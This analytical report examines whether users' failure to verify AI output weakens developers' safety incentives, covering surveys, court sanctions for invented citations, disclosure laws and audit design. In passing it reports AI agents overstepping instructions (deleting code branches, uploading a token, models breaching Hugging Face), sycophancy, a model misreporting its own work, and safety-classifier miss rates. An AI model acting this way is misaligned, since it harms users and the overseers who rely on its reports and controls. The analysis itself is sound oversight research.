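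People who distrust a tool can still have reasons not to check it. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI, which fits the idea that checking competes with other demands on their time. Employees who trusted AI more were also somewhat less likely to engage critically with its output, even after the researchers accounted for factors such as knowledge of AI.

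If trust means reduced checking, a wary employee who skips a check has trusted the AI on that occasion, and puts no more pressure on the developer than a trusting one. Attitudes and use can even move in opposite directions. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, the share of employees using AI at work in 17 surveyed countries rose from 54% to 67%, while their average reported trust in it fell slightly.

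When an employee doesn't check an AI's work, other people can't easily make up for it if they don't know AI was involved. In the survey, 57% of employees who use AI had hidden their use of it or presented its work as their own at least once.

This fieldwork is almost two years old and predates much of the spread of AI agents. Newer surveys are smaller. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students in technical subjects. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two was 0.01, so how much people trusted chatbots was almost unrelated to whether they said they double-checked.

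That result doesn't rule out a modest link. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12, with a plausible range from −0.28 to 0.04. That range includes a slight tendency for trusting people to check less, as in the Melbourne survey. People may also overstate how much they check. Only about one in ten disagreed that they double-check, but in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, which logged page visits, nearly a third of participants never opened an ordinary website to check an answer.

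Users who have encountered errors seem to check more. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had problems with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the rest. Users may check more because they expect errors, but they could also report more errors because they check. Slow connections and expensive data make checking harder, yet Oyemike and colleagues found little or no link between these problems and whether people verified.

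### How researchers check code

Asking people whether they check AI output doesn't measure how well they check it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 written accounts from researchers who program, nearly all in the United States. In 2025, each researcher described one recent task for which they had used AI and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

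Running the code was the most common check, described in 53% of accounts. Inspecting the output appeared in about 23%, reading the code in 19%, automated tests in 3% and review by a colleague in 2%. Running a program reveals errors that make it crash, but a program can run without crashing and still calculate the wrong average. Scientists often can't spot such an error from the output, because they wrote the program to find an answer they didn't already know.

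The same researchers reported more rigorous habits in general. About 29% said they regularly use unit tests, which check small parts of a program automatically, and 34% said they regularly use code review. This difference doesn't prove they lowered their standards for AI code, because an account of one task may omit a routine step. O'Brien and colleagues also counted vague phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code.

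The researchers' confidence that they could evaluate the AI's output was not reliably linked to the checks they reported. It was more closely linked to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could have done the work without it. Someone can therefore feel sure they checked the output properly even if their check would miss most serious errors. Users who check code only by running it put much more pressure on the developer to make it run than to make it correct.

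### Invented citations in court

Court filings are the best-documented examples of people using AI output without checking it. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The list had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill.

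The list tripled in less than ten months, but more people were using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for invented cases, so the increase doesn't show that lawyers became three times as careless. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes Charlotin's caution that the list covers only court decisions, not every fake citation. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no errors. Court filings also get unusual scrutiny, because the other side gains by finding a mistake. A false reference in an internal company report may never get that scrutiny.

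*From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with false citations, including his response to the court's demand for an explanation. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a decision on the merits. In October, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The article mentions no payment by an AI developer.

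The three rounds of AI review did not catch the invented citations, which supports Catalini and colleagues' doubt about using AI as the checker. Looking up each citation in a legal database would have exposed them.

In a second New York case, a lawyer let other people file papers under his name that he hadn't written or reviewed. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) recounts that one brief still contained a chatbot's remark that it was offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". In 2025, the court imposed a financial penalty on the lawyer and his client together, mainly for reasons other than AI. In June 2026, after a series of further motions citing invented cases, it granted the other side's request for sanctions in full. Here too, the penalties fell on the side that used the AI.

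A document can go unchecked even when several people are responsible for it. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that two of them received $3,000 sanctions, while the third, who said he had received the filing at the last minute, was not fined.

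Fines alone give lawyers only a modest reason to check. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 526 US cases in 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026, with just over $1.15 million in recorded monetary sanctions, or about $1,000 per case. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and each citation takes three minutes to look up. Checking 60 citations then costs $900, so an average fine would justify checking only if the filing were almost certain to contain invented citations and the lawyer almost certain to be caught. Damage to a lawyer's reputation and career is a stronger incentive. The client may lose even more, but has little control over whether the lawyer checks.

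Legal Reader reports that 60% of the US cases with invented citations involved people representing themselves. They may take longer than a lawyer to look up a citation, and they may not recognise a doubtful one.

In these cases the user bears the sanction, whereas in *Trust or Check?* the developer is sanctioned for an unsafe product. Penalising users puts some pressure on developers if it leads lawyers to abandon a tool that keeps producing fictitious cases, but not if they correct the citations and keep using it. Whether developers can be liable for such errors is a separate legal question.

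### When the developer is also the user

A developer does suffer from its product's mistakes when its own staff rely on the product. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its coding agent went further than an employee intended. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches from a shared repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. It also tried to change a live database. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone had approved these actions, so they aren't clear cases of a failure to check, but any damage fell on Anthropic.

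Anthropic used examples from this log to design the classifier that now reviews its customers' commands. When a developer's own staff run into faults in its product, the developer has a reason to make the product safer even if customers stop checking it. This incentive is strongest for faults that affect software engineering, because an AI company's staff are much less likely to run into an invented court case or a wrong dose in a medical answer.

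## How developers behave when users do not check

The third step in the argument that careless users make AI less safe is the claim that developers spend less on safety when customers check less. This claim is about the reasons to fix faults that come from customers. Developers also have a reason that doesn't depend on customers, which is that they run into their own products' faults.

Good evidence that developers do less to make their products safe when users stop checking would start with a change in users' vigilance unrelated to the product's safety. Suppose a company removed the source links from one of its two chatbots to tidy up the screen, and that chatbot's users began checking half as often. Independent testers could then run the same safety tests on both chatbots over the next few releases. If both faced the same rivals and laws, and only the one without links fell behind, the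 drop in checking would be the likely cause. The developer's safety budget would be better evidence, because a product can become safer through general improvements in AI while its developer puts in less effort.

No published study appears to have measured how developers' behavior changes when users stop checking AI systems. Such a study would be difficult because developers seldom disclose what they spend on safety, only a handful of companies build the leading models, and competition and regulation have changed along with users' habits. The indirect evidence is mostly product changes and what customers did after a failure became public.

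### Disappearing medical disclaimers

Chatbots give medical disclaimers less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers explicitly stating that the model was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

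The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model attached disclaimers to 81% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medicines and drug interactions, a rate that could hardly fall further. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But their figures for individual models imply a 2025 average of about 10%, mainly because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 69% of chest X-rays. The trend is clearer across versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which added disclaimers to 11.7% of mammogram readings in the May 2024 version, 1.7% in the August version and none in the November version.

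None of this shows that developers save money on safety, since a disclaimer costs almost nothing. A company might drop one because users find it annoying or because the product has become more accurate. Models that read the images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64), and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the decline to particular design decisions. They also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and they accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that appears only in an app.

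Removing disclaimers may also reduce safety only slightly, since a standard warning made no difference to how often medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. And because disclaimers are meant to prompt users to check, developers who remove them may be causing inattention rather than responding to it.

AI companies commonly tell users in their terms of service to check outputs before relying on them. The clause applies whether or not anyone follows it, so it is weak evidence of how developers respond when users become careless. It makes users responsible for checking, but few people have the terms open when they are deciding whether to believe an answer. A developer that keeps the clause and drops the disclaimer can still point to the clause after an accident, but users lose the reminder they were more likely to see.

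### Learning from users who haven't checked

Users' failure to check can also make a product worse even when nobody decides to be less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to how the company trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more responses like those that scored well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

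A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether they checked it. Suppose users choose between a correct answer and a wrong but agreeable one. Those who check always choose the correct answer, while 60% of those who don't check choose the agreeable one. The correct answer is then chosen more often only if more than one user in six checks. If fewer do, training on these choices pushes the model towards agreeable mistakes, even if the developer spends as much on safety as before.

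Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process did not include a test for it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

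OpenAI's release of a sycophantic update supports the rival explanation that weak safety work comes from uncertainty, because OpenAI had no routine way of measuring the fault. It doesn't look like an attempt to exploit users' inattention. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after starting the release. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over such problems even when trial users are happy. This commitment is meant to protect users from something they may not object to, although only OpenAI can see how well it is kept.

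### Customers who stayed

If customers stay after a well-publicized safety failure, a developer has even less reason to fear losing them over failures that only a careful user would discover. Two episodes in 2026 give some idea of whether customers stay.

The first began around the new year, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into near-nude images and post them on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children, according to a document that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published. The group defined sexual images broadly and included images of people in swimwear.

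Grok's share of the US chatbot market rose during the scandal, from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia reported in TimesLIVE's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok’s US market share jumps amid sexualised images backlash* (2026). Over the previous 11 months, its share had grown by an average of only about 1.1 percentage points a month. The technology journalist Kantrowitz (2026) also noted that downloads surged just as the news broke.

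Many of these users probably wanted the feature that caused the harm. In *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, Bell (2026) reports that sexual and similar content accounts for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. A person who asks Grok to undress a stranger learns nothing by checking the result, which fits the case in *Trust or Check?* where an unsafe product still benefits its user.

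Making Grok safer also lost xAI downloads, on top of the work of adding a filter. On 15 January, X stopped Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people, but left the tools available in the separate Grok app and website, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore users are flocking to Elon Musk's Grok despite deepfake controversy*. It also limited some functions to paying users. Social Media Today reports that downloads of the app then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. The restrictions can't explain the whole drop, because charging for a feature reduces demand and interest caused by a scandal might have faded anyway. But if they explain even a third of it, Grok lost about four million downloads a month because of them.

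Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) summarises a *Wired* investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician still accessible on Grok's website in June, despite the curbs. So xAI did limit its spending on safety where customers wouldn't reward it, but inattention seems to have mattered little compared with what those customers wanted.

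The second episode was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own unreleased models had caused the break-in during a test of their hacking abilities. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, tracks the share of US businesses that pay each AI developer. OpenAI's share was 39.5% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. It was 39.7% in July and 39.8% in August, the first full month after the disclosure, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

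OpenAI was already growing more slowly than Anthropic before the break-in, and the gap between their growth rates narrowed in both months. Consumers didn't leave in large numbers either. In July, Blacker's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that every major chatbot app except Meta's was flat or down in the US, so the weakness wasn't specific to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide then grew from just over 1 billion at the end of August to 1.2 billion in the autumn, according to figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

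Ramp's percentages wouldn't change if a business halved its spending on OpenAI without cancelling. Spending per employee among the heaviest buyers of AI fell by 9.7% in August. Ramp attributes this to summer holidays and price cuts, and doesn't break the fall down by developer.

The break-in also harmed an outside company, but ChatGPT kept working as usual, so customers could not have learned of it by checking answers. The episode therefore suggests that customers don't punish a developer for harm to others, but it doesn't show what they would do if their own data had leaked.

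Customers can react quickly when they care about the issue. OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War on 28 February 2026. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) found that American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before. They objected to a political decision they had read about in the news, so they didn't have to check anything. Even so, a few days later the app's daily users in the US were only 2% below the previous week's level, whereas *Trust or Check?* requires more than 11% of users to be ready to leave.

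### A safeguard for users who had stopped checking

Anthropic did the opposite of what the argument predicts in response to inattentive users. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so that a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It cited evidence, including its experiment with testers, that many users approve prompts by reflex. Anthropic also stopped charging those customers for the classifier's computing. It brought in an outside firm, Apollo Research, to look for attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

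Here a developer learned that its users weren't checking and spent money on a safeguard as a result. *Trust or Check?* treats safety only as a cost to the developer, but this safeguard also made the product more useful. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for hours, and Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic presumably also sells more computing when agents run longer. The case shows that inattention can create demand for a safeguard that saves users time. It is much weaker evidence about safeguards that slow a product down or protect people who aren't customers.

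Whether switching to auto mode made users safer depends on how carefully they had reviewed actions before. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been carefully approving every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although users' lack of vigilance prompted the new default.

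Auto mode also requires users to judge the classifier instead of each command, and they can't learn how good it is from ordinary use. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and that a user's agent runs 100 commands a day. If the classifier misses 7% of dangerous commands, one gets through about every 143 days, and if the miss rate doubled, one would get through about every 71 days. No individual could detect that change in a reasonable time. Someone with the records of 10,000 such users could see daily misses rise from about 70 to 140, provided that they could recognise a miss.

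Since Anthropic now pays for the classifier, a cheaper and less accurate one would save it money, and few customers would notice. There is no sign that it has done this, and the work with Apollo suggests otherwise. But the incentive described in the third step now applies to the classifier that supervises the agent, rather than to the agent itself. Users' attention to individual commands no longer does much to restrain that incentive, so somebody has to check the classifier.

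Apollo did some of that by keeping back a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. On these, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Holding attacks back stops a developer from preparing for them, but Anthropic still chose the tester and published the results itself. The classifier in the original version was also a Claude model, which raises the problem of shared blind spots. Anthropic reduced one such risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade it.

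One competent test of a classifier protects every user and takes far less work than having each of them read dozens of prompts a day. But if a fault goes undetected, all of them are exposed at once.

### Customers with bargaining power

Large businesses are best placed to demand such tests because they can employ security staff, ask for evidence before signing a contract, and threaten to switch to a competitor. They also account for much of the spending on AI. In July 2026, the top 1% of businesses on Ramp spent about $8,000 per employee on AI, compared with about $12 at the median firm. A developer deciding whether safety pays should therefore count revenue rather than users, and a few demanding companies could supply the 11% that *Trust or Check?* requires.

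Many users can easily switch AI providers. In January, 46.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for AI, while 35.9% paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). At least 8.6% must have paid both, and these firms could move work between them without finding a new supplier. Consumers are less mobile, since 86% of people use just one chatbot, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026).

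Anthropic gave its biggest customers more say over auto mode. Individual subscribers got a week's notice of the new default, although they could switch it off. Anthropic left auto mode optional at first on its Enterprise plan so that administrators had time to review it. The difference may reflect bargaining power, but a careful company might do the same because large organisations have more systems that could be damaged. If a bank negotiates stricter settings only for its own staff, other users don't benefit.

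There is little evidence that businesses use their leverage to obtain safer models. Ramp describes pressure on price, with firms steering staff away from the most expensive models. Businesses also have little access to the facts about a model's safety. After the July break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done, and for $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). If the victim of a break-in has to bargain for such records, an ordinary customer is unlikely to see them unless its contract grants access.

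### Racing and outside pressure

Competition could keep safety spending low even if every user were vigilant. In February 2026, while Grok was under investigation in several countries, an xAI executive told staff that the company had generated six billion images in 30 days, six times Google's recent figure. Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* reports that OpenAI had missed an internal target of a billion users by the end of 2025 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position loses something by delaying a release, even if its customers check carefully.

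These cases don't show whether developers cut safety work because they are racing rivals or because users don't check. If racing is the cause, developers should cut safety work when a rival gets close, including work on faults that users would easily notice. If users' inattention is the cause, the cuts should fall mainly on things users can't see, and should persist even without a close rival.

Neither easily explains OpenAI's conduct after the break-in. Its customers had stayed and its rivals were close, yet it promised to spend more on safeguards, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In September it cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised or report accurately on its own work, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model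 due to safety concerns* (2026) reports.

By then governments, journalists and researchers were all watching the company, and they may have put pressure on it that customers did not. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra launched unprompted cyberattacks in simulations more often than two earlier models had.

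Products have also improved in ways that inattentive users might never have demanded. In August, OpenAI said that its updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult financial, medical and legal questions (Asianet Newsable, *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*). Quality therefore doesn't have to decline as users relax, but it's still possible that the error rate would be even lower if more people checked.

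Developers plausibly spend less on safety when users stop checking, but this is unproven. No case here shows a developer cutting its safety work because it had learned that users were checking less, and Anthropic, which did learn this, added a safeguard. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that customers seldom punish a developer for harm to others. For that kind of harm, more vigilant users would probably change little, and the pressure on developers has to come from outside the market.

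## Transparency and cheap audits

Customers who can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one can't reward the developer that made the safe one. Supporters of transparency rules and audits want experts to examine each developer and publish what they find, so that users don't all have to repeat the work. If a million users each needed ten minutes to look into a developer, they would spend about 167,000 hours in total. Five auditors working full-time for three months would spend about 2,500 hours, or nine seconds per user.

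The result also has to be quick to read. In *Trust or Check?*, an unsafe product wastes 80 minutes of a user's time over ten rounds, on the scale used earlier. An accurate report that takes 20 minutes to read is therefore worth reading before adopting the product only if more than a quarter of developers are unsafe. A grade that takes ten seconds to read is worth reading if more than 1 in 480 are. Quick checking did a lot to keep products safe in that game, but only because users who found a problem left.

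### Checking an answer and checking a developer

Sources and uncertainty marks help a user check a particular answer and can save a lot of work, as in Ahuja's test. But they put little pressure on the developer if users correct the errors and keep using the product.

Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and certificates help people judge the developer. A lawyer can't use them to check whether a particular citation is real, but they can influence whether a law firm buys the product.

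### What the law requires

Three American states have recently passed laws on the most advanced models. The laws place their main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. None of them requires a chatbot to cite its sources or mark doubtful answers.

| Law | Starts | Main duties | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
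| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | The framework and reports; anonymous incident totals from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same, with incident totals from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Also a summary of the audit and a redacted copy |
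| EU AI Act, transparency rules | August 2026 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; label some AI-generated content | A notice or label |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Document the system, explain its limits and allow human oversight | Little directly, since the instructions go to the organisation using the system |

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The public sees much less about what goes wrong, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, as the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows.

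*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps individual incident reports confidential. Late negotiations replaced much of the original bill with text from California's law but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

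*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and the transparency rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

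Since developers write their own frameworks, a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it. The law gives the auditor access to the relevant documents but doesn't require the auditor to test a model. A clean audit is therefore better evidence that a developer follows its framework than that its products are safe.

All three laws also focus on catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, serious crimes without human supervision, or a model that evades control. An invented court case or a wrong dose for one patient falls well outside that definition. Members of the public can report incidents to each state, but few will see one that qualifies.

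The EU's rules come closer to everyday use. Their transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 regardless of a system's risk class, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me?* lists interactive AI, synthetic content, emotion recognition and deepfakes among the subjects these duties cover. Telling customers that they are talking to a machine may prompt them to check its answers, but it doesn't tell them how often the machine is wrong.

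In July 2026, the EU postponed its stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to systems built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New Application Dates High Risk AI System Rules*.

Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The people in charge are also meant to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. General warnings did little in the experiments described earlier, so being able to override a system may matter more than knowing about the bias. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance,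 without an outside auditor.

An ordinary user can act on very little of this. Reports on new models must state the models' intended uses, which could deter someone from using a model for a purpose its developer never tested. From 2028, a determined user could also read the Illinois audit summaries. Purchasing staff at a hospital or bank could do more, since they can ask a developer to explain a failed audit before they sign a contract.

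### How much companies disclose

Companies decide for themselves what to publish beyond these legal minimums. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores leading developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, published in December 2025.

Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original questions, and it was also the first to cover Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta was in both editions and fell from 60 to 31, but the change in questions affects that comparison too. The evidence that disclosure is low is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it declined.

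Stanford University (2025) reports that the 13 companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top. The four companies that sell only to other businesses were much more open than the other nine. They earned about five times as many points on questions about the resources behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may be demanding the information, although four companies are too few to establish that.

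The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model. Companies were most secretive about their training data, computing resources, and how people use their models and with what effects. The secrecy about use matters most here because outsiders can't tell how often users catch errors unless developers publish what they know.

### Reports that nobody reads

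An audit changes a developer's incentives only if people act on it. Suppose that in the game from *Trust or Check?*, an auditor examines each product before its release and some customers refuse any product that fails. If the auditor catches every unsafe developer, safety becomes more profitable once about 10% of customers refuse failed products. If the auditor catches 60% of unsafe developers, the share of customers needed rises to about 17%.

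Very few people read long disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. If safety frameworks are read as rarely, their readers are far too few to pressure a developer by themselves.

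People may still respond to a disclosure that is short and hard to miss. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards, and restaurants displayed their A, B or C in the window. Cities in the county made the cards compulsory at different times, which Jin and Leslie (2003) used in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* to compare inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores also improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

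The finding that restaurant grades reduced illness has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, and that illness fell as the outbreak passed. The same method showed similar "effects" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

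The finding that customers responded to grades is still useful for AI policy, but it doesn't show that restaurants became safer. Inspectors may have become more generous once a lost point could drop a restaurant below an A. Grading AI developers would tempt evaluators in the same way. The grade would also be harder to design, because the same chatbot can be good at drafting emails and dangerous as a source of medical advice.

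Disclosures can also work through a few expert readers. Journalists, insurers and purchasing departments can read a long audit report and pass on a one-line verdict. This weakens the objection that ordinary users will never read the report, but the report must be detailed enough for experts to judge. Under the Illinois law, developers may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify what they remove.

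### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A quick, prominent grade is worthless if the auditor isn't honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, such as soot and dust, but the true share was 59%.

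The researchers then ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator in 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. In response, the plants cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount overall, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

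The trial changed several things at once, so it's unclear which of them made auditors honest. But it shows that companies can change their behaviour when audits become more truthful, even if no customer reads the results. The plants had reason to fear the regulator, which could impose heavy penalties on serious polluters.

The Illinois law adopts only part of this design. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The law doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's work, and state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the report.

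Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat model without creating a new tax. The state can already charge large developers a fee to cover the law's administrative costs, so lawmakers could let it use such fees to hire and assign auditors. Random assignment would offer less protection if only two or three firms had the skills to audit an advanced AI developer, because each firm would repeatedly audit the same few companies.

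### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

A government that pays auditors from public funds must decide what to pay them for. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, model a government that wants good audits but can't tell good auditors from poor ones. A good auditor spends more on staff and tools, so it earns 1 unit less per company than a poor one. It catches unsafe companies 60% of the time, while a poor auditor never does.

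Companies compete in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. Each sees how good its auditor is and then decides whether to build safely. In the main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If its auditor catches it, the company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. At this speed advantage, the payoffs imply that once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%, two companies would do better if both built safely. Left alone, they keep skipping safety work until the risk exceeds about 78%.

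A government might offer auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which Bova et al. call an adversarial incentive. But when a company sees that it has a good auditor, it builds safely, so the auditor earns no bounty and can't recover its extra costs. Good auditors then give up or cut back, and companies return to unsafe work.

Bova et al. propose paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back if the government discovers that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. They call this a vigilant incentive. The table shows what an auditor earns per company when the bounty or payment is 1.2 units.

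| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Advance payment: good auditor | Advance payment: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With a bounty of 1.2, good auditors earn less than poor ones in every case. A bounty above 1.67 would reward good auditors as long as companies were always unsafe. But once companies adapt, no bounty is large enough, because a good auditor then catches nobody and loses 1 unit whatever the reward for a catch.

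When auditors are paid in advance and companies adapt, a good auditor does better than a poor one because its presence keeps the companies safe and it keeps the payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of a good audit. In the simulations, this was enough to make good auditors common and reduce unsafe development.

Auditors can become complacent too. If companies build safely regardless of who audits them, a poor auditor keeps the full 1.2 and avoids the cost of doing the job well. Poor auditing then becomes more common, which eventually makes unsafe development profitable again. Users in *Trust or Check?* stopped checking for the same reason.

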